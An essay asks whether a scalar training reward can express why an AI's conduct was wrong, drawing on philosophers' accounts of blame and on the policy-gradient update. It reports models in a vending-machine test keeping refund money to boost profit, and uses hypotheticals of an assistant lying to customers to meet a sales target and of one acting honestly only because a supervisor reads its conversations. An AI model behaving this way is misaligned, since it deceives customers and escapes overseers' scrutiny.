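# Whether a scalar reward signal can express why conduct was wrong

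## What would it mean for a reward to say why conduct was wrong?

In reinforcement learning, a computer system tries something, receives a number that rates the attempt, and changes so as to earn higher numbers later. Companies that build language models use it to correct conduct as well as to teach skills, so a model that misleads a user during training may get a low number. By contrast, on the accounts of blame given by the philosophers T. M. Scanlon and R. Jay Wallace, someone who blames another person judges the reasons that person acted on and the regard for others that the act showed. A single number, or scalar, seems able to express little of this. How much it can express depends partly on what a moral criticism contains and partly on how training works.

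### The refund case

A shop uses a language model as a sales assistant. A customer wants to return a kettle, and the assistant replies that no refund is available. Four different things might have happened.

- Version A: the shop does refund kettles, and the assistant has worked this out correctly from the policy. It tells the customer the opposite in order to protect a sales target.
- Version B: the shop does refund kettles, but the assistant misread the policy carelessly, taking a clause about clearance items to cover everything.
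- Version C: the shop does refund kettles, but somebody had given the assistant a false policy document, and it reported accurately what the document contained.
- Version D: there really is no refund. The assistant tells the customer so, and adds a jibe about people who buy kettles without reading the terms.

A grader, either a person or another program, then scores the reply. It gives −1 in versions A, B and D. It may also give −1 in version C, since that customer also received false information.

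A case close to version B reached a Canadian tribunal, though the error ran in the opposite direction. In November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot suggested to Jake Moffatt, who was booking a flight after a grandmother's death, that passengers could apply for the bereavement fare retroactively, which the airline did not allow. Rivers (2024) set out the ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* under the heading "Reasons for Decision". Thompson (2024) reports in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, which amounted to negligent misrepresentation, and that Moffatt received $650.88 in damages. That sum alone would fit deliberate fraud as well as a careless error, so a reader has to consult the reasons to know which it was.

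Version A has a rough counterpart in a simulated vending-machine business that Andon Labs uses to test models. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a customer for an expired Snickers bar, then kept the money because "every dollar matters". TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the later Claude Opus 5 ignored complaints that should have led to refunds and finished with a record average balance of $11,182. Withholding refunds helps with the models' task, which was to make more money than their rivals, but a grader who cared about the customer would have to score the same conduct quite differently.

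### Actions, rewards and policies

Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2nd ed., 2018) describes a learner that takes an action in some situation, called a state, and receives from its environment "a single number called the reward". A negative reward is a penalty. The learner's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and rewards are the main basis for changing it. If a low reward follows an action, training may shift the policy towards some other action in the same state. For the sales assistant, the state is the conversation so far and any documents it has, the action is its reply, and the policy is the set of probabilities it gives to all the replies it might produce.

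In games and robotics, a reward may follow every move, but with language models one reward commonly covers a whole reply (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). So in version D, the −1 applies to both the true sentence about refunds and the jibe.

Sutton and Barto also distinguish evaluative from instructive feedback. Reinforcement learning uses evaluative feedback, which indicates how good the chosen action was but not whether a better one existed. Supervised learning, in which a system copies labelled examples, uses instructive feedback, which supplies the correct action whatever the learner did. Neither kind includes the reason an action was wrong. If a trainer gave the assistant a model answer ("You can return the kettle within thirty days"), the assistant would have the right reply but no explanation of what was wrong with the old one. It might work that out by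 comparing the two replies, but the comparison would be identical for versions A and B.

People use the word "reward" loosely for several things that need separate names here. A reward, or reward signal, is one number for one action or one whole attempt, such as the −1 for the kettle reply. A reward function is the rule that assigns a number to every situation and action. In the usual notation it is R(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s. The shop could write a simple one by hand:

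R(s, a) = −1 if reply a misstates the refund policy or insults the customer, and 0 otherwise.

A person who reads this rule can see two separate grounds for a penalty. The assistant in training receives only the rule's output for each reply, and that output is −1 whichever ground applied. Whoever writes the rule must also decide whether "misstates" means departing from the shop's real policy, in which case version C is penalized, or departing from the policy document the assistant had, in which case it is not.

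Nobody has managed to write a rule of this kind for good conversation in general, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to do the scoring. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the process into two parts. Reward modelling turns people's rankings of answers into a numerical reward function. Fine-tuning then uses that function to make preferred answers more probable and unfavoured ones less so. In the most common version, people pick the better of two replies to the same question, and developers fit the reward model so that the chosen replies tend to score higher. The model can then score replies that nobody has read.

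Reasons may already be missing from the choices people make. Two people might both prefer a plain refusal to the reply in version D, one because the reply is mocking and the other because the refusal is shorter. Their choices would look identical in the data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its main title with Lambert's book, describes such feedback as noisy, subjective and heterogeneous.

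### Reasons and verdicts

Someone who asks why the reply in version A was wrong is asking for what philosophers call a normative reason, a fact that counts for or against an act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a joke whose being funny is a reason to tell it and whose potential to embarrass someone is a reason not to. Whether one ought to tell it depends on whether either reason outweighs or otherwise defeats the other. *Reasons for Action* distinguishes normative reasons from motivating reasons, the considerations people actually act on. In version A, the fact that the reply would deceive the customer is a normative reason against giving it. The sales target is the assistant's motivating reason, if the term applies to a language model at all.

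In *Normative Reasons*, Logins defends the view that normative reasons are appropriate answers to "Why?" questions such as "Why should I do this?" On this view, a correction in the refund case conveys the reason if it enables the receiver to answer "Why should I not have told the customer that?" The answer refers to deceit for version A and contempt for version D.

A verdict is an overall judgment that conduct was right or wrong, or better or worse, without the grounds for it. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) make a closely related distinction between overall categories, which give the final assessment after taking in everything relevant, and contributory categories, which feed into that assessment without settling it. Their example is a person who has promised to meet a friend for dinner and comes across a drowning child. The verdict is that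 saving the child is right. But the promise still counts for something, and it explains why the person feels the need to apologise to the friend. Someone who received only the verdict would not know that an apology was in order.

Even a verdict can be ambiguous, as in version C. The encyclopedia discusses a case from the philosopher Judith Thomson in which someone comes home and flips a light switch, which by a freak coincidence burns a neighbour. Given all the facts, the person ought not to have flipped the switch, but given what they knew, flipping it was fine. Some philosophers hold that only facts accessible to the agent bear on what the agent ought to do, while others accept two kinds of "ought" for different purposes. An assistant that trusted a forged policy document is in much the same position. A −1 in version C could be a sound judgment of what happened to the customer but an unfair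 judgment of the assistant, and the number doesn't show which the grader meant.

### Direction, degree and reason

A correction could convey at least three things: direction (do less of this), degree (how bad the act was), and reason (the fact that made it wrong).

A penalty signals that an assistant should do less of something, but it doesn't identify what. In version A, the fault is the claim that no refund is available, so an assistant would improve by making that claim less often to customers who are owed a refund. In version D, the claim is true and the fault is the jibe. An assistant that responded to the penalty by making the claim less often would start promising refunds that do not exist, and it might keep the jibe. The four versions call for different repairs. In version A, the assistant should stop deceiving customers to protect sales. In version B, it should read more carefully,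 and in version D, it only needs to be more polite. In version C, the assistant may need no correction, but the shop should replace the document.

The severity of a wrong is separate from the reason it was wrong. A grader could rank three faults by severity, giving −3 for the lie, −2 for the mockery and −1 for the careless misreading. But an assistant that received −2 could not tell from the number alone whether it had mocked someone or told a smaller lie, because two wrongs can be equally bad for different reasons. Conversely, a note reading "you deceived the customer" gives the reason but doesn't show how serious the deception was, since some deceptions are trivial.

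Versions A, B and C can produce the same reply word for word. A grader who sees only that reply cannot tell them apart, so a written critique would do no better than a number. The interesting case is the one where the grader knows what went wrong and the only doubt is whether the reward can express it.

The other complication is that numbers can encode anything. Computers already store every sentence as digits, and a grader and a learner could agree in advance that −1.01 means deceit and −1.02 means carelessness. Those digits would be labels, like the numbers on football shirts, and would have nothing to do with how bad the act was. Reinforcement learning treats the reward as a quantity to add up, average and increase, so it would treat −1.02 as just slightly worse than −1.01.

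If a grader knows why a reply was wrong, and training treats the reward as a quantity to maximise, how much of the direction, the degree and the reason can the learner recover from the reward?

### Why the question is disputed

If versions A, B and D all receive −1, no calculation based on the −1 alone can tell them apart, whereas a short sentence could distinguish them. But learners seldom have only that number to work with.

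An assistant receives many rewards during training. Over thousands of conversations, it might be penalized for false statements in polite replies and for insults in truthful ones, but not for polite and truthful refusals. The pattern separates dishonesty from rudeness, although no single reward does. It is harder to say whether a pattern of penalties amounts to a reason or only marks out where a reason applies.

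The receiver may also know a good deal already. An employee who lied to a customer and finds a bare "−1" next to the transcript will probably understand what it is for. She supplies the reason herself and learns from the mark only that somebody objected. A language model may be able to do something similar, because before this kind of training it has already processed a vast amount of human writing, much of it about lying and rudeness. This can be described either as the number conveying the reason to a well-informed reader or as the reader guessing. The choice matters most where guesses go wrong, as they easily could in version C.

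Researchers have mostly argued about a related claim, the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton put forward in 2004. It holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected total of a single scalar reward. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* reports a 2023 discussion in which Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas extended the idea to morality, using the example of people who clear up their litter partly because others approve. Approval may well explain some of this behaviour, but the example does not show that approval conveys what is wrong with littering. A person could respond to approval for years while thinking only about their reputation.

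Critics of the hypothesis doubt that one scale is enough. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that encoding goals in a scalar reward means giving up incomparability and incommensurability, the ideas that some goods cannot be ranked against each other or measured in a common unit. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues argue for vector rewards, which keep a separate number for each objective, partly because they think scalar rewards carry unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour. Knoks and Slavkovik come closest to the refund case. They think a reward signal is best understood as how good or bad an action is in some respect, and find it strange that the standard set-up allows only one such respect. They add that reasons should be "something more than mere numbers". Some engineers seem to share the worry. *Reason-guided Human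 Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a reward model trained on people's preferences alone with one trained on their reasons as well.

The two disputes are independent, however. The reward hypothesis is about whether some stream of rewards could represent a goal. Someone could accept it and still deny that the −1 for the kettle reply conveys anything about deceit, while someone who rejects it because honesty and profit have no common measure could still expect a model trained on enough text to infer from a single −1 that it should not have lied.

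## What does blame say about a wrongdoer?

Blaming the assistant for the kettle reply seems to involve more than marking the reply down with a −1, but philosophers disagree about what else it involves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) sorts their theories into four groups, which identify blame with a judgment, with an emotion, with a desire or change of intention, or with whatever plays a certain role, such as protest. If blame were only a bad mark, a number could express nearly all of it, but a judgment about why somebody acted as they did would be harder to express as a number.

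### Blame as grading

J. J. C. Smart's paper "Free Will, Praise and Blame" (1961) gives the theory of blame that most resembles a reward signal. Smart begins with "dispraise", the opposite of praise. To dispraise people is to grade them as members of some kind, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smart thought this no different from judging one supermarket apple better than the others. In the master's thesis *The Structure of Blame and its Relation to the Moral Emotions* (2017), Yashinsky explains that for Smart, praise and dispraise matter because they encourage desirable behaviour and deter undesirable behaviour.

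On this view, a bare −1 might be almost enough, because it ranks the reply below others and makes similar replies rarer. But for Smart, blame also implies that the person is responsible for the fault. A referee who writes that a young philosopher's prose is poor doesn't imply this, and so has dispraised the philosopher without blaming them. In version C of the refund case, where the assistant trusted a false document, −1 might be a fair grade for the reply without being grounds for blame.

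Other philosophers also compare blame to bookkeeping, but with a record kept for each person. Michael Zimmerman describes blaming someone as judging that there is a "debit" in their moral ledger, and Jonathan Glover wrote of an informal balance sheet that records actions to assess a person's moral worth. Rewards fit this view quite well, since each has a sign and a size and the training program adds them up.

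Susan Wolf objects that people can grade almost anything. Hieronymi (2004), in *The Force and Fairness of Blame*, quotes Wolf's examples of earthquakes, defective tyres and broken machines, which can all do harm but which no one blames as they would a normal adult. The usefulness of blame raises another difficulty, which Mason (2011), in *Blame*, calls a "wrong kind of reason problem". The fact that blaming a man would reform him doesn't show that he is blameworthy, just as the benefits of believing a falsehood don't show that it is credible. Penalizing the assistant in version C might well be useful if it learned to check documents against other sources. The shop would then have a reason to penalize the assistant, but the assistant would be no more at fault.

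P. F. Strawson, whose essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) shaped most later work on blame, thought that accounts like Smart's overlook how much people care about the attitudes that others' conduct reveals. As Yashinsky recounts, Strawson contrasted ordinary involvement with a person with an "objective" stance, which treats the person as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". A developer might readily accept that description, since developers train models. Smart's account probably describes what a reward is for, but it leaves out most of what a grader has in mind when they read version A and conclude that the assistant cheated a customer to protect a sales target.

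### Scanlon on reasons and relationships

Scanlon's account of blame in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) centres on the wrongdoer's reasons and starts from friendship. Suppose your friend Joe makes cruel jokes about you at a party. Friendship has standards for how friends should act and what attitudes they should have, and the jokes suggest that Joe's attitudes fall short. You might stop trusting him with secrets, see less of him, or end the friendship.

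On this account, you judge Joe blameworthy if you judge that his action shows something about his attitudes that, in the words Mason quotes, "impairs the relations that others can have with him or her". You blame him if you also revise your own attitudes, expectations and intentions towards him in the ways that judgment makes appropriate. For instance, Joe had a claim to your trust as long as he kept to the standards of the friendship. He has undermined that claim himself, so he has no good complaint when you withdraw your trust.

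Most wrongs do not involve friends. George Sher points out that the victim of a car theft usually has no relationship with the thief. Scanlon replies that all rational beings stand in a "moral relationship" with one another, and that wrongdoing can damage this relationship too. On his view, people may refuse to make agreements with a wrongdoer or help with his projects, and they need not take pleasure in his successes. But they must not leave him to drown, because some duties hold unconditionally. Mason finds this too mild for the worst cases, such as when a mother sees the man who abused her child for years fall drunk into a swimming pool.

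In version A, a customer who learned about the sales target would have reason to stop relying on the assistant, even about things other than kettles. In version C, the same customer would have reason to doubt the shop's paperwork but not the assistant's honesty.

Scanlon distinguishes the permissibility of an act from its meaning. *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility* (Lillehammer 2010) explains the distinction through two questions. The deliberative question is whether someone may do something. For Scanlon, the answer depends on whether it is permitted by a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. The critical question is whether the person took account of the right considerations in the right way when deciding to do it. If I break a promise for selfish reasons, the act is normally wrong because I promised, and my selfishness is a fault in how I decided.

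An act's meaning is the significance, for the agent and others, of the agent's willingness to do it for the reasons he did. Grover's review of *Moral Dimensions* notes that on this account only the meaning depends on the agent's reasons, and only the meaning bears on blame. Permissible acts can therefore have ugly meanings. Lillehammer gives the example of a Mafioso who occasionally pays for a restaurant meal because he feels like showing off. The payment is permissible because the host is owed the money, but the Mafioso has given no thought to the host's needs or entitlements.

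Suppose an assistant grants a refund that a customer is owed, but only because it has worked out that a supervisor reads refund conversations. A grader would give the reply full marks, and would be right that it was permissible. But the reply's meaning depends on why the assistant granted the refund, and that reason should worry the next customer if nobody reads their conversation.

Lillehammer doubts that an act's permissibility can always be separated from its meaning. In one example, I tell your friends, in front of you, that you entered a talent competition and that the judges turned away in disgust. It is true, and they would have found out eventually, but I say it purely to humiliate you. My reason seems to be part of what makes the act wrong. Scanlon could answer that the basic wrong is taking advantage of someone's vulnerability and that my intention matters only derivatively. Lillehammer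 replies that the intention is bound up with what kind of act it was. Version D, in which the assistant adds a jibe to a true answer, is similar if the jibe was meant to belittle. Lillehammer and Scanlon disagree about what makes the act wrong, but both think that my reasons count against me.

### Wallace on expectations and resentment

R. Jay Wallace builds on Strawson's "reactive attitudes", the responses such as resentment and gratitude that people have to how others treat them. He sets out his view mainly in *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994), which Yashinsky reconstructs in detail. Wallace distinguishes two senses of "expect". Expecting the bus at nine is a prediction, while expecting you to tell me the truth is a demand. Unlike predictions, demands have a fixed tie to certain emotions. To hold someone to a demand is to be "susceptible to a certain range of emotions" if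 the person flouts it, or at least to believe that those emotions would then be appropriate.

Wallace limits the emotions involved in blame to resentment, indignation and guilt. Roughly, people feel resentment when someone wrongs them, indignation when someone wrongs a third party, and guilt over their own wrongs. Wallace also requires that the demands behind these emotions be moral ones that the blamer accepts, partly because of irrational guilt. Someone brought up as a Catholic, for example, may feel guilty about breaking rules they no longer believe in.

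Resentment always involves a belief that somebody has flouted a demand, and that belief both explains the feeling and gives it a target. Sadness is not on the list because it requires no such belief. A person can feel sad because it is raining, or for no reason at all. A customer in version A would resent the lie, and a customer in version D would resent the mockery. So Wallace treats blame as an emotion, but one with content that the blamer could put into words.

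It also has to be fair to hold the person responsible. According to *Feeling Good*, First Things' review of the 1994 book, Wallace looks to principles of fairness for the conditions of responsibility. He attributes to moral beings "general powers of reflective self-control", meaning the powers to grasp moral reasons and to govern one's behaviour by them. Small children have these powers only in part, and it is far from clear that a language model has them at all. If it does not, then on Wallace's account it is a mistake to resent the assistant, however badly it behaves. A developer could still want the assistant to learn what customers would resent in a human assistant, and why.

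### Whether blame needs feeling

On Wallace's account, someone can judge a colleague blameworthy without feeling anything, provided they believe that resentment or indignation would be fitting, but actually blaming the colleague requires feeling such an emotion. In "Dispassionate Opprobrium" (2011), Wallace used this requirement to object to Scanlon's account, which "leaves the blame out of blame", in a slogan that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats. One can revise one's plans about a person without emotion, but Wallace argues that to blame them, one must be "exercised by what they have done".

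The argument depends on a distinction between recognising that something has value and valuing it. Someone might agree that honesty is important and recommend it to others, yet feel nothing when they discover a lie. Wallace thinks such a person recognises the value of honesty without really valuing it.

Mason makes a similar complaint. Scanlon allows that someone who blames Joe for the jokes "might just feel sad". In Mason's version, the jokes are about Scanlon, who goes by Tim, and Joe's indulgent mother overhears them. "Telling cruel jokes about Tim makes him sad," she tells her son. She objects to an unwelcome outcome that Joe produced, but leaves out that Joe owed Tim better treatment. If everyone accepted her description, she would have shielded Joe from blame.

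For Scanlon, taking a friend's blameworthiness seriously means coming to see oneself as having different reasons in dealing with the friend and intending to act on them. An emotion alone is "too thin" for that, since I could be furious with Joe on Saturday and lend him my car on Sunday as if nothing had happened. Sher adds that people seem able to blame Nero for the burning of Rome without resenting him. Wallace's defenders answer that people merely judge Nero blameworthy without blaming him. Yashinsky sides with Scanlon because the emotions Wallace describes only express a judgment of blameworthiness and leave no room for the various ways people respond to it. However, Wolf describes a hot-headed but loving family whose members blame one another without thinking that their relationships have suffered, which is a difficulty for Scanlon's account.

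Wallace has since narrowed the claim. *The Politics of Grievance and Other Pathologies of Influence* (2024) describes moral blame as "a protean phenomenon" that people can interpret in different ways, one of which involves resentment, indignation and guilt. Wallace still thinks this kind of blame has advantages. Anger reflects a continuing investment in a relationship, whereas Scanlon's blamer withdraws from it.

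When assessing rewards, the judgment in blame matters more than the anger, since a typed critique is no more resentful than a −1. Wallace's account of that judgment stresses the demand that the wrongdoer flouted, while Scanlon's stresses the attitudes that the act revealed. Blame seems to respond to the quality of a person's will, yet people tend not to blame others unless they have actually violated a requirement, which Wallace acknowledges is puzzling. A full statement of what someone is to blame for would therefore mention both the demand and the attitudes.

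### Hieronymi on disregard

Blame hurts more than criticism of one's cooking, and many philosophers have explained this by adding something to the judgment, such as an angry feeling or a threat of punishment. Hieronymi thinks the judgment alone can explain most of blame's force. Being the target of someone else's unpleasant emotion is not serious enough to explain it. Many plain descriptions, such as news of a relative's health, have force because of what they are about. The judgment that a person showed disregard for someone has force for the same reason. People care about standing in relations of mutual regard and about having others recognise their goodwill, so a judgment that denies this goodwill changes how they stand with one another.

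Blame differs from grading, even very serious grading. A grade marks how far something falls short of a standard, and a bad chess move can fall short too. On Hieronymi's account, I resent the disregard for me that your action communicated, and I am not much concerned with your performance as such.

The difference affects what the wrongdoer has to do next. A person criticised for any choice, even a chess move, is expected either to justify it or to admit the error and avoid repeating it. But Hieronymi writes that after you wrong someone, "it will not do for you then simply to alter your future behavior". You also have to attend to the damaged relationship, perhaps with an apology or some other gesture of goodwill. If Hieronymi is right, a training update, which alters future behaviour, does for the assistant in version A what a coach's correction does for a chess player, but it lacks the part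 peculiar to moral criticism. Developers could reward the assistant for apologising, but that would again be changing its behaviour.

Some philosophers object to identifying blame with a judgment. A conspirator may recognise that a partner's crime showed terrible disregard for the victims and still admire its skill, so the judgment does not seem sufficient for blame. Hanna Pickard argues that it isn't necessary either, since people sometimes blame others they know to be blameless. Wallace adds that emotions such as resentment change the significance of the judgment they accompany. Hieronymi does not claim that blame consists only of the judgment. She suggests that resentment involves a set of judgments about how serious the disregard was and about the standing of the wrongdoer and the victim, and that learning the wrongdoer was a child or "a mere instrument of some other will" would undermine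 it.

Even a critic can accept that a judgment of disregard is at the core of ordinary blame. People can write down a judgment and dispute it, for example, "The assistant lied to the customer because it cared more about the sales target than about what the customer was owed." A penalty resembles a consequence more than a judgment. In *I'll Bet You Think This Blame Is About You*, Hieronymi (2018) reports wide agreement among philosophers that being responsible for something means deserving certain consequences for it, but thinks there is "something off, or askew" in this idea.

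### Excuses and justifications

We can test whether reasons belong to the content of blame by holding the act constant, varying the reasons, and seeing whether the blame changes. Justifications and excuses provide this test in ordinary life. A justification shows that the act was not wrong, while a person with an excuse deserves less blame, or none, for something that did go wrong.

If the customer had taken the kettle from the shop's shelf ten minutes earlier, and the assistant knew this, it would have a justification for saying "No refund is available." In version C, the assistant instead has an excuse, because it showed no disregard for anybody. The customer still received false information and may have lost money, and the shop probably owes an apology.

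Version B is harder because the assistant meant no harm but misread the policy through carelessness. Brink and Nelkin (2024) include negligence among the things people blame themselves for, along with being inconsiderate towards a friend going through a difficult time. So a lack of concern can be enough for blame, even without malice. Most people would blame a careless assistant less than a lying one, but they would still blame it. They would blame it even less if the policy were so badly drafted that a careful reader could have misread it too.

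The customer sees the same sentence in versions A, B and C, yet the appropriate blame ranges from serious to mild to none, so blame must depend on more than the words. Judging an act *wrong* is also different from judging someone *blameworthy*, though the two judgments inform each other. *What is an Excuse* (2018) suggests that blaming responses can help people notice exactly what someone did wrong, as when a person first feels insulted and later works out how they were mistreated.

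Blame also seems to depend on the outcome, even when the reasons are the same. Version A could end with a human colleague noticing the lie and paying the refund, or with the customer going home without the money. The assistant shows the same disregard either way, but many people would blame it more if the customer went without the refund. Wallace lists this apparent sensitivity to luck among the things a theory of blame has to explain. It is a reason to include what happened, as well as why, in an account of blame's content.

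### Thin and thick terms

Philosophers call words such as "bad" and "wrong" thin because they evaluate something but barely describe it. Thick words, such as "dishonest", "cruel" and "careless", do both. Calling a reply dishonest criticises it and implies that the speaker was trying to mislead. Calling an act cruel implies that someone suffered, or was likely to, and that the agent was indifferent to the suffering or wanted it.

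Many thick terms for wrongdoing partly describe the agent's state of mind, so an excuse can make them inapplicable. The reply in version C is still inaccurate and bad for the customer, but it is not dishonest. A single thick word can also explain why an act was wrong, as in Lillehammer's talent-competition story. Lillehammer argues that recognising the remark as an act of humiliation would normally be "sufficient to explain what is wrong with it", without any deeper explanation.

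A −1 resembles the word "bad". Three thick words would be enough to separate the blameworthy versions of the refund case: "dishonest" for A, "careless" for B and "contemptuous" for D. These words would still leave out a good deal, including motive. "Dishonest" applies equally to an assistant that lied to protect a sales target and one that falsely told a customer her old kettle was charming to spare her feelings.

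Philosophers also disagree about whether a thick term can be separated into a description and an evaluation. Some think "dishonest" just means "tried to mislead, which is bad", in which case a number could supply the badness and another source the description. Others hold that nobody could pick out which acts are cruel without sharing, or at least understanding, the evaluation. On that view, the description depends on the evaluation, so adding a number to a neutral account of the facts would not recover the meaning of "cruel".

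### The four parts of blame's content

These accounts suggest four things that a person who blames someone typically has in mind.

1. **The act:** what the person did, including its effects. "You told a customer who was owed a refund that there was none."
2. **The expectation breached:** the demand that the act violated, which Wallace emphasises. "You shouldn't deceive customers."
3. **The reasons or will behind it:** the considerations on which the person acted and the regard or disregard that this showed, which are central for Scanlon and Hieronymi. "You did it for the sales target, and what the customer was owed didn't count with you."
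4. **What this means for others:** how people now have reason to treat the person, and what the person owes them. "Customers can't take your word when a sale is at stake, and you owe this one an apology."

The normative reason against an act comes mainly from the act together with the expectation it violates. The motivating reason is part of the will behind the act. Each of these parts can be more or less serious, so seriousness is not a separate part. For example, a lie can cost a customer five pounds or five hundred, and it can come from mild indifference or spite.

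Applied to the refund case, and setting aside whether a language model really has a will, the list gives the following.

| | Version A | Version B | Version C | Version D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Denied a refund that was owed | Denied a refund that was owed | Denied a refund that was owed | Gave a true answer with a jibe |
| Expectation breached | Do not deceive customers | Take care over what you tell them | None by the assistant | Do not belittle people |
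| Reasons or will | Put sales above the customer's claim | Paid too little attention | Reported the document in good faith | Showed contempt |
| Meaning for others | Distrust its word when sales are at stake | Check its reading of policies | Replace the document | Trust its facts, but expect rudeness |

Smart might regard much of this as unnecessary. If the purpose of dispraise is to improve conduct, the grader needs to identify the act, rate it and know whether the agent was responsible, and the other entries matter only so far as they serve that purpose. They often would, since carelessness and deceit need different corrections.

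No list may be able to cover blame as a whole. *What's the Point of Blame* (2017) argues that blame is too disunified for a single analysis to be very illuminating, since it includes reproaching oneself for a failed marriage, rebuking someone face to face, and criticising people who are not there. Portmore, in *Self-Blame, Non-Moral Blame, and Blame for the Non-Agential*, adds that people blame themselves for bad taste and poor athletic performance. The four parts fit the cases in which one agent wrongs another, which are the cases that matter for the sales assistant, but they do not define blame.

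### Blame that nobody hears

A person can have all four parts in mind and keep quiet about them. Hieronymi notes that one could blame somebody "while behaving just as before", and that someone else could convincingly fake blame. The blamer may have good reasons for silence. Brink and Nelkin point out that it can be inappropriate to blame people who are blameworthy. Portmore observes that people also blame the dead, who cannot receive the message.

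Some theories tie blame more closely to communication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a family of views on which the function of blame is to protest against someone's conduct or character, and a protest usually has an audience. Wallace models constructive blame on a grievance that one person addresses to another in a way that invites a response. On such views, private blame is less central, or unfinished. But the customer who says nothing still has something definite to protest about, so even on these views the content of the protest is distinct from its delivery.

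People can also convey this content without blaming anyone. Menges, in *How Not to Defend Moral Blame*, describes reformers who want people to criticise wrongdoers in less harmful and more productive ways instead of blaming them, with Martin Luther King Jr. and Mahatma Gandhi as possible models. A calm explanation of what was wrong in version A could cover every entry in its column of the table.

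A grader may therefore know exactly why the assistant's reply was wrong and still enter −1, which may not convey any of that knowledge to the assistant. Similarly, a customer who discovers the lie in version A and quietly takes her business elsewhere has blamed the assistant in Scanlon's sense, but the shop sees only one fewer sale. A program that blames nobody can still be informative if it prints "you deceived the customer" whenever a reply contradicts the refund policy. How much a learner recovers from a −1 or a printed message is a separate question, which experiments on punishment as communication examine in people.

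## What does a single penalty tell a model in training?

When a grader enters −1 for the kettle reply, a training program uses that number to adjust the assistant's parameters, the billions of values that determine what it is likely to write. A short calculation shows which part of the change comes from the grader and which from the assistant.

### From a score to an update

Let π(y | x) be the probability that the assistant gives reply y in conversation x. Training tries to raise the expected reward J, the average reward over all possible replies, weighted by how likely each reply is:

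J = Σ π(y | x) · R(x, y), summed over all replies y

The program needs to know how J would change if each parameter changed slightly. The list of these slopes is called the gradient, written ∇J. Changing the parameters changes the probabilities but not the rewards, so

∇J = Σ R(x, y) · ∇π(y | x)

Nobody could add this up directly, because the assistant could write far more replies than anyone could score. But the slope of a logarithm is ∇log π = ∇π / π, so we can replace ∇π with π · ∇log π:

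∇J = Σ π(y | x) · R(x, y) · ∇log π(y | x)

This is an average over replies, weighted by their probabilities, so the program can estimate it by having the assistant write a few replies and scoring only those.

The last step is to subtract a baseline b from every reward, often the average reward for replies to the same question. This leaves the overall average unchanged. The probabilities always sum to 1, so the sum of π · ∇log π over all replies is the slope of a constant, which is zero. It does make the estimates less erratic. The reward minus the baseline is the advantage, A, and the change in the parameters after one reply is

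change = η · A · ∇log π(y | x)

where η is a step size that the developers choose. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, write the same rule as a sum over tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model produces one at a time.

The term ∇log π(y | x) is the direction in parameter space that would make this reply more likely. The program moves the parameters in that direction if the advantage, A, is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. The grader affects only A, which sets the sign of the step and scales its size. The conversation, the reply and the assistant's current parameters determine which parameters move and in what proportions, so the program could compute the direction before the grader read the reply.

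### Three possible replies

Suppose the assistant in version A can give only three replies. It lies ("No refund is available") with probability 0.5, tells the truth ("You can return it within thirty days") with probability 0.3, and evades the question ("Have you seen our new range of kettles?") with probability 0.2.

Language models produce such probabilities from raw scores called logits. The model raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results sum to 1. If π is the probability of the reply the assistant gave, the slope of log π with respect to that reply's logit is 1 − π. The slope with respect to any other reply's logit is minus that other reply's probability. If the assistant lies, the three slopes are 0.5, −0.3 and −0.2. With an advantage of −1 and a step size of 1 on the logits, the lie's logit falls by 0.5 and the other two rise by 0.3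 and 0.2.

| Reply | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | 0.50 | −0.5 | 0.32 |
| Truth | 0.30 | +0.3 | 0.43 |
| Evasion | 0.20 | +0.2 | 0.26 |

(The last column adds up to 1.01 because of rounding.) The truth is now the most likely reply, as the grader would want. But evasion has also become more likely, and it may be wrong for the same reason as the lie, since the customer still doesn't learn that the shop owes her a refund. The calculation did not use the meaning of the replies. If the assistant had started with evasion at 0.3 and the truth at 0.2, the same penalty would have made evasion the most likely reply, at 0.43.

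Suppose the assistant evades the next customer's question and gets another −1. The probability of evasion drops to 0.10 and that of the truth rises to 0.54, but the probability of the lie goes back up from 0.32 to 0.36. An employee whose manager had told her twice not to mislead customers would not normally lie more often after the second warning. Further penalties would eventually make both bad replies rare, but each one only lowers the probability of the reply the assistant gave and spreads the difference among the other replies.

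This can work very well when the remaining replies are mostly good. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on 7,500 problems by penalizing its wrong answers and never rewarding right ones. Its first-try accuracy on a standard test rose from 63.2% to 75.7%, close to the 76.6% that an ordinary method achieved with both kinds of answer. Their analysis of the gradient shows that a penalty lowers the sampled token and raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities, which is the same pattern as in the table apart from an extra factor. They conclude that penalties refined what the model already knew and did not introduce entirely new behaviour.

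*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) builds on this result to argue that, in general, it is more efficient to specify what a model should avoid than what it should do, because errors are discrete and can be listed, while good responses vary continuously with the context. That seems plausible for arithmetic but less convincing for the sales assistant, because there are countless ways to mislead a customer, and the most likely alternative to a lie may be another way to mislead. A penalty doesn't have to describe the right answer if the model would otherwise have given it, and the mathematics model could already solve most of the test problems at the first attempt.

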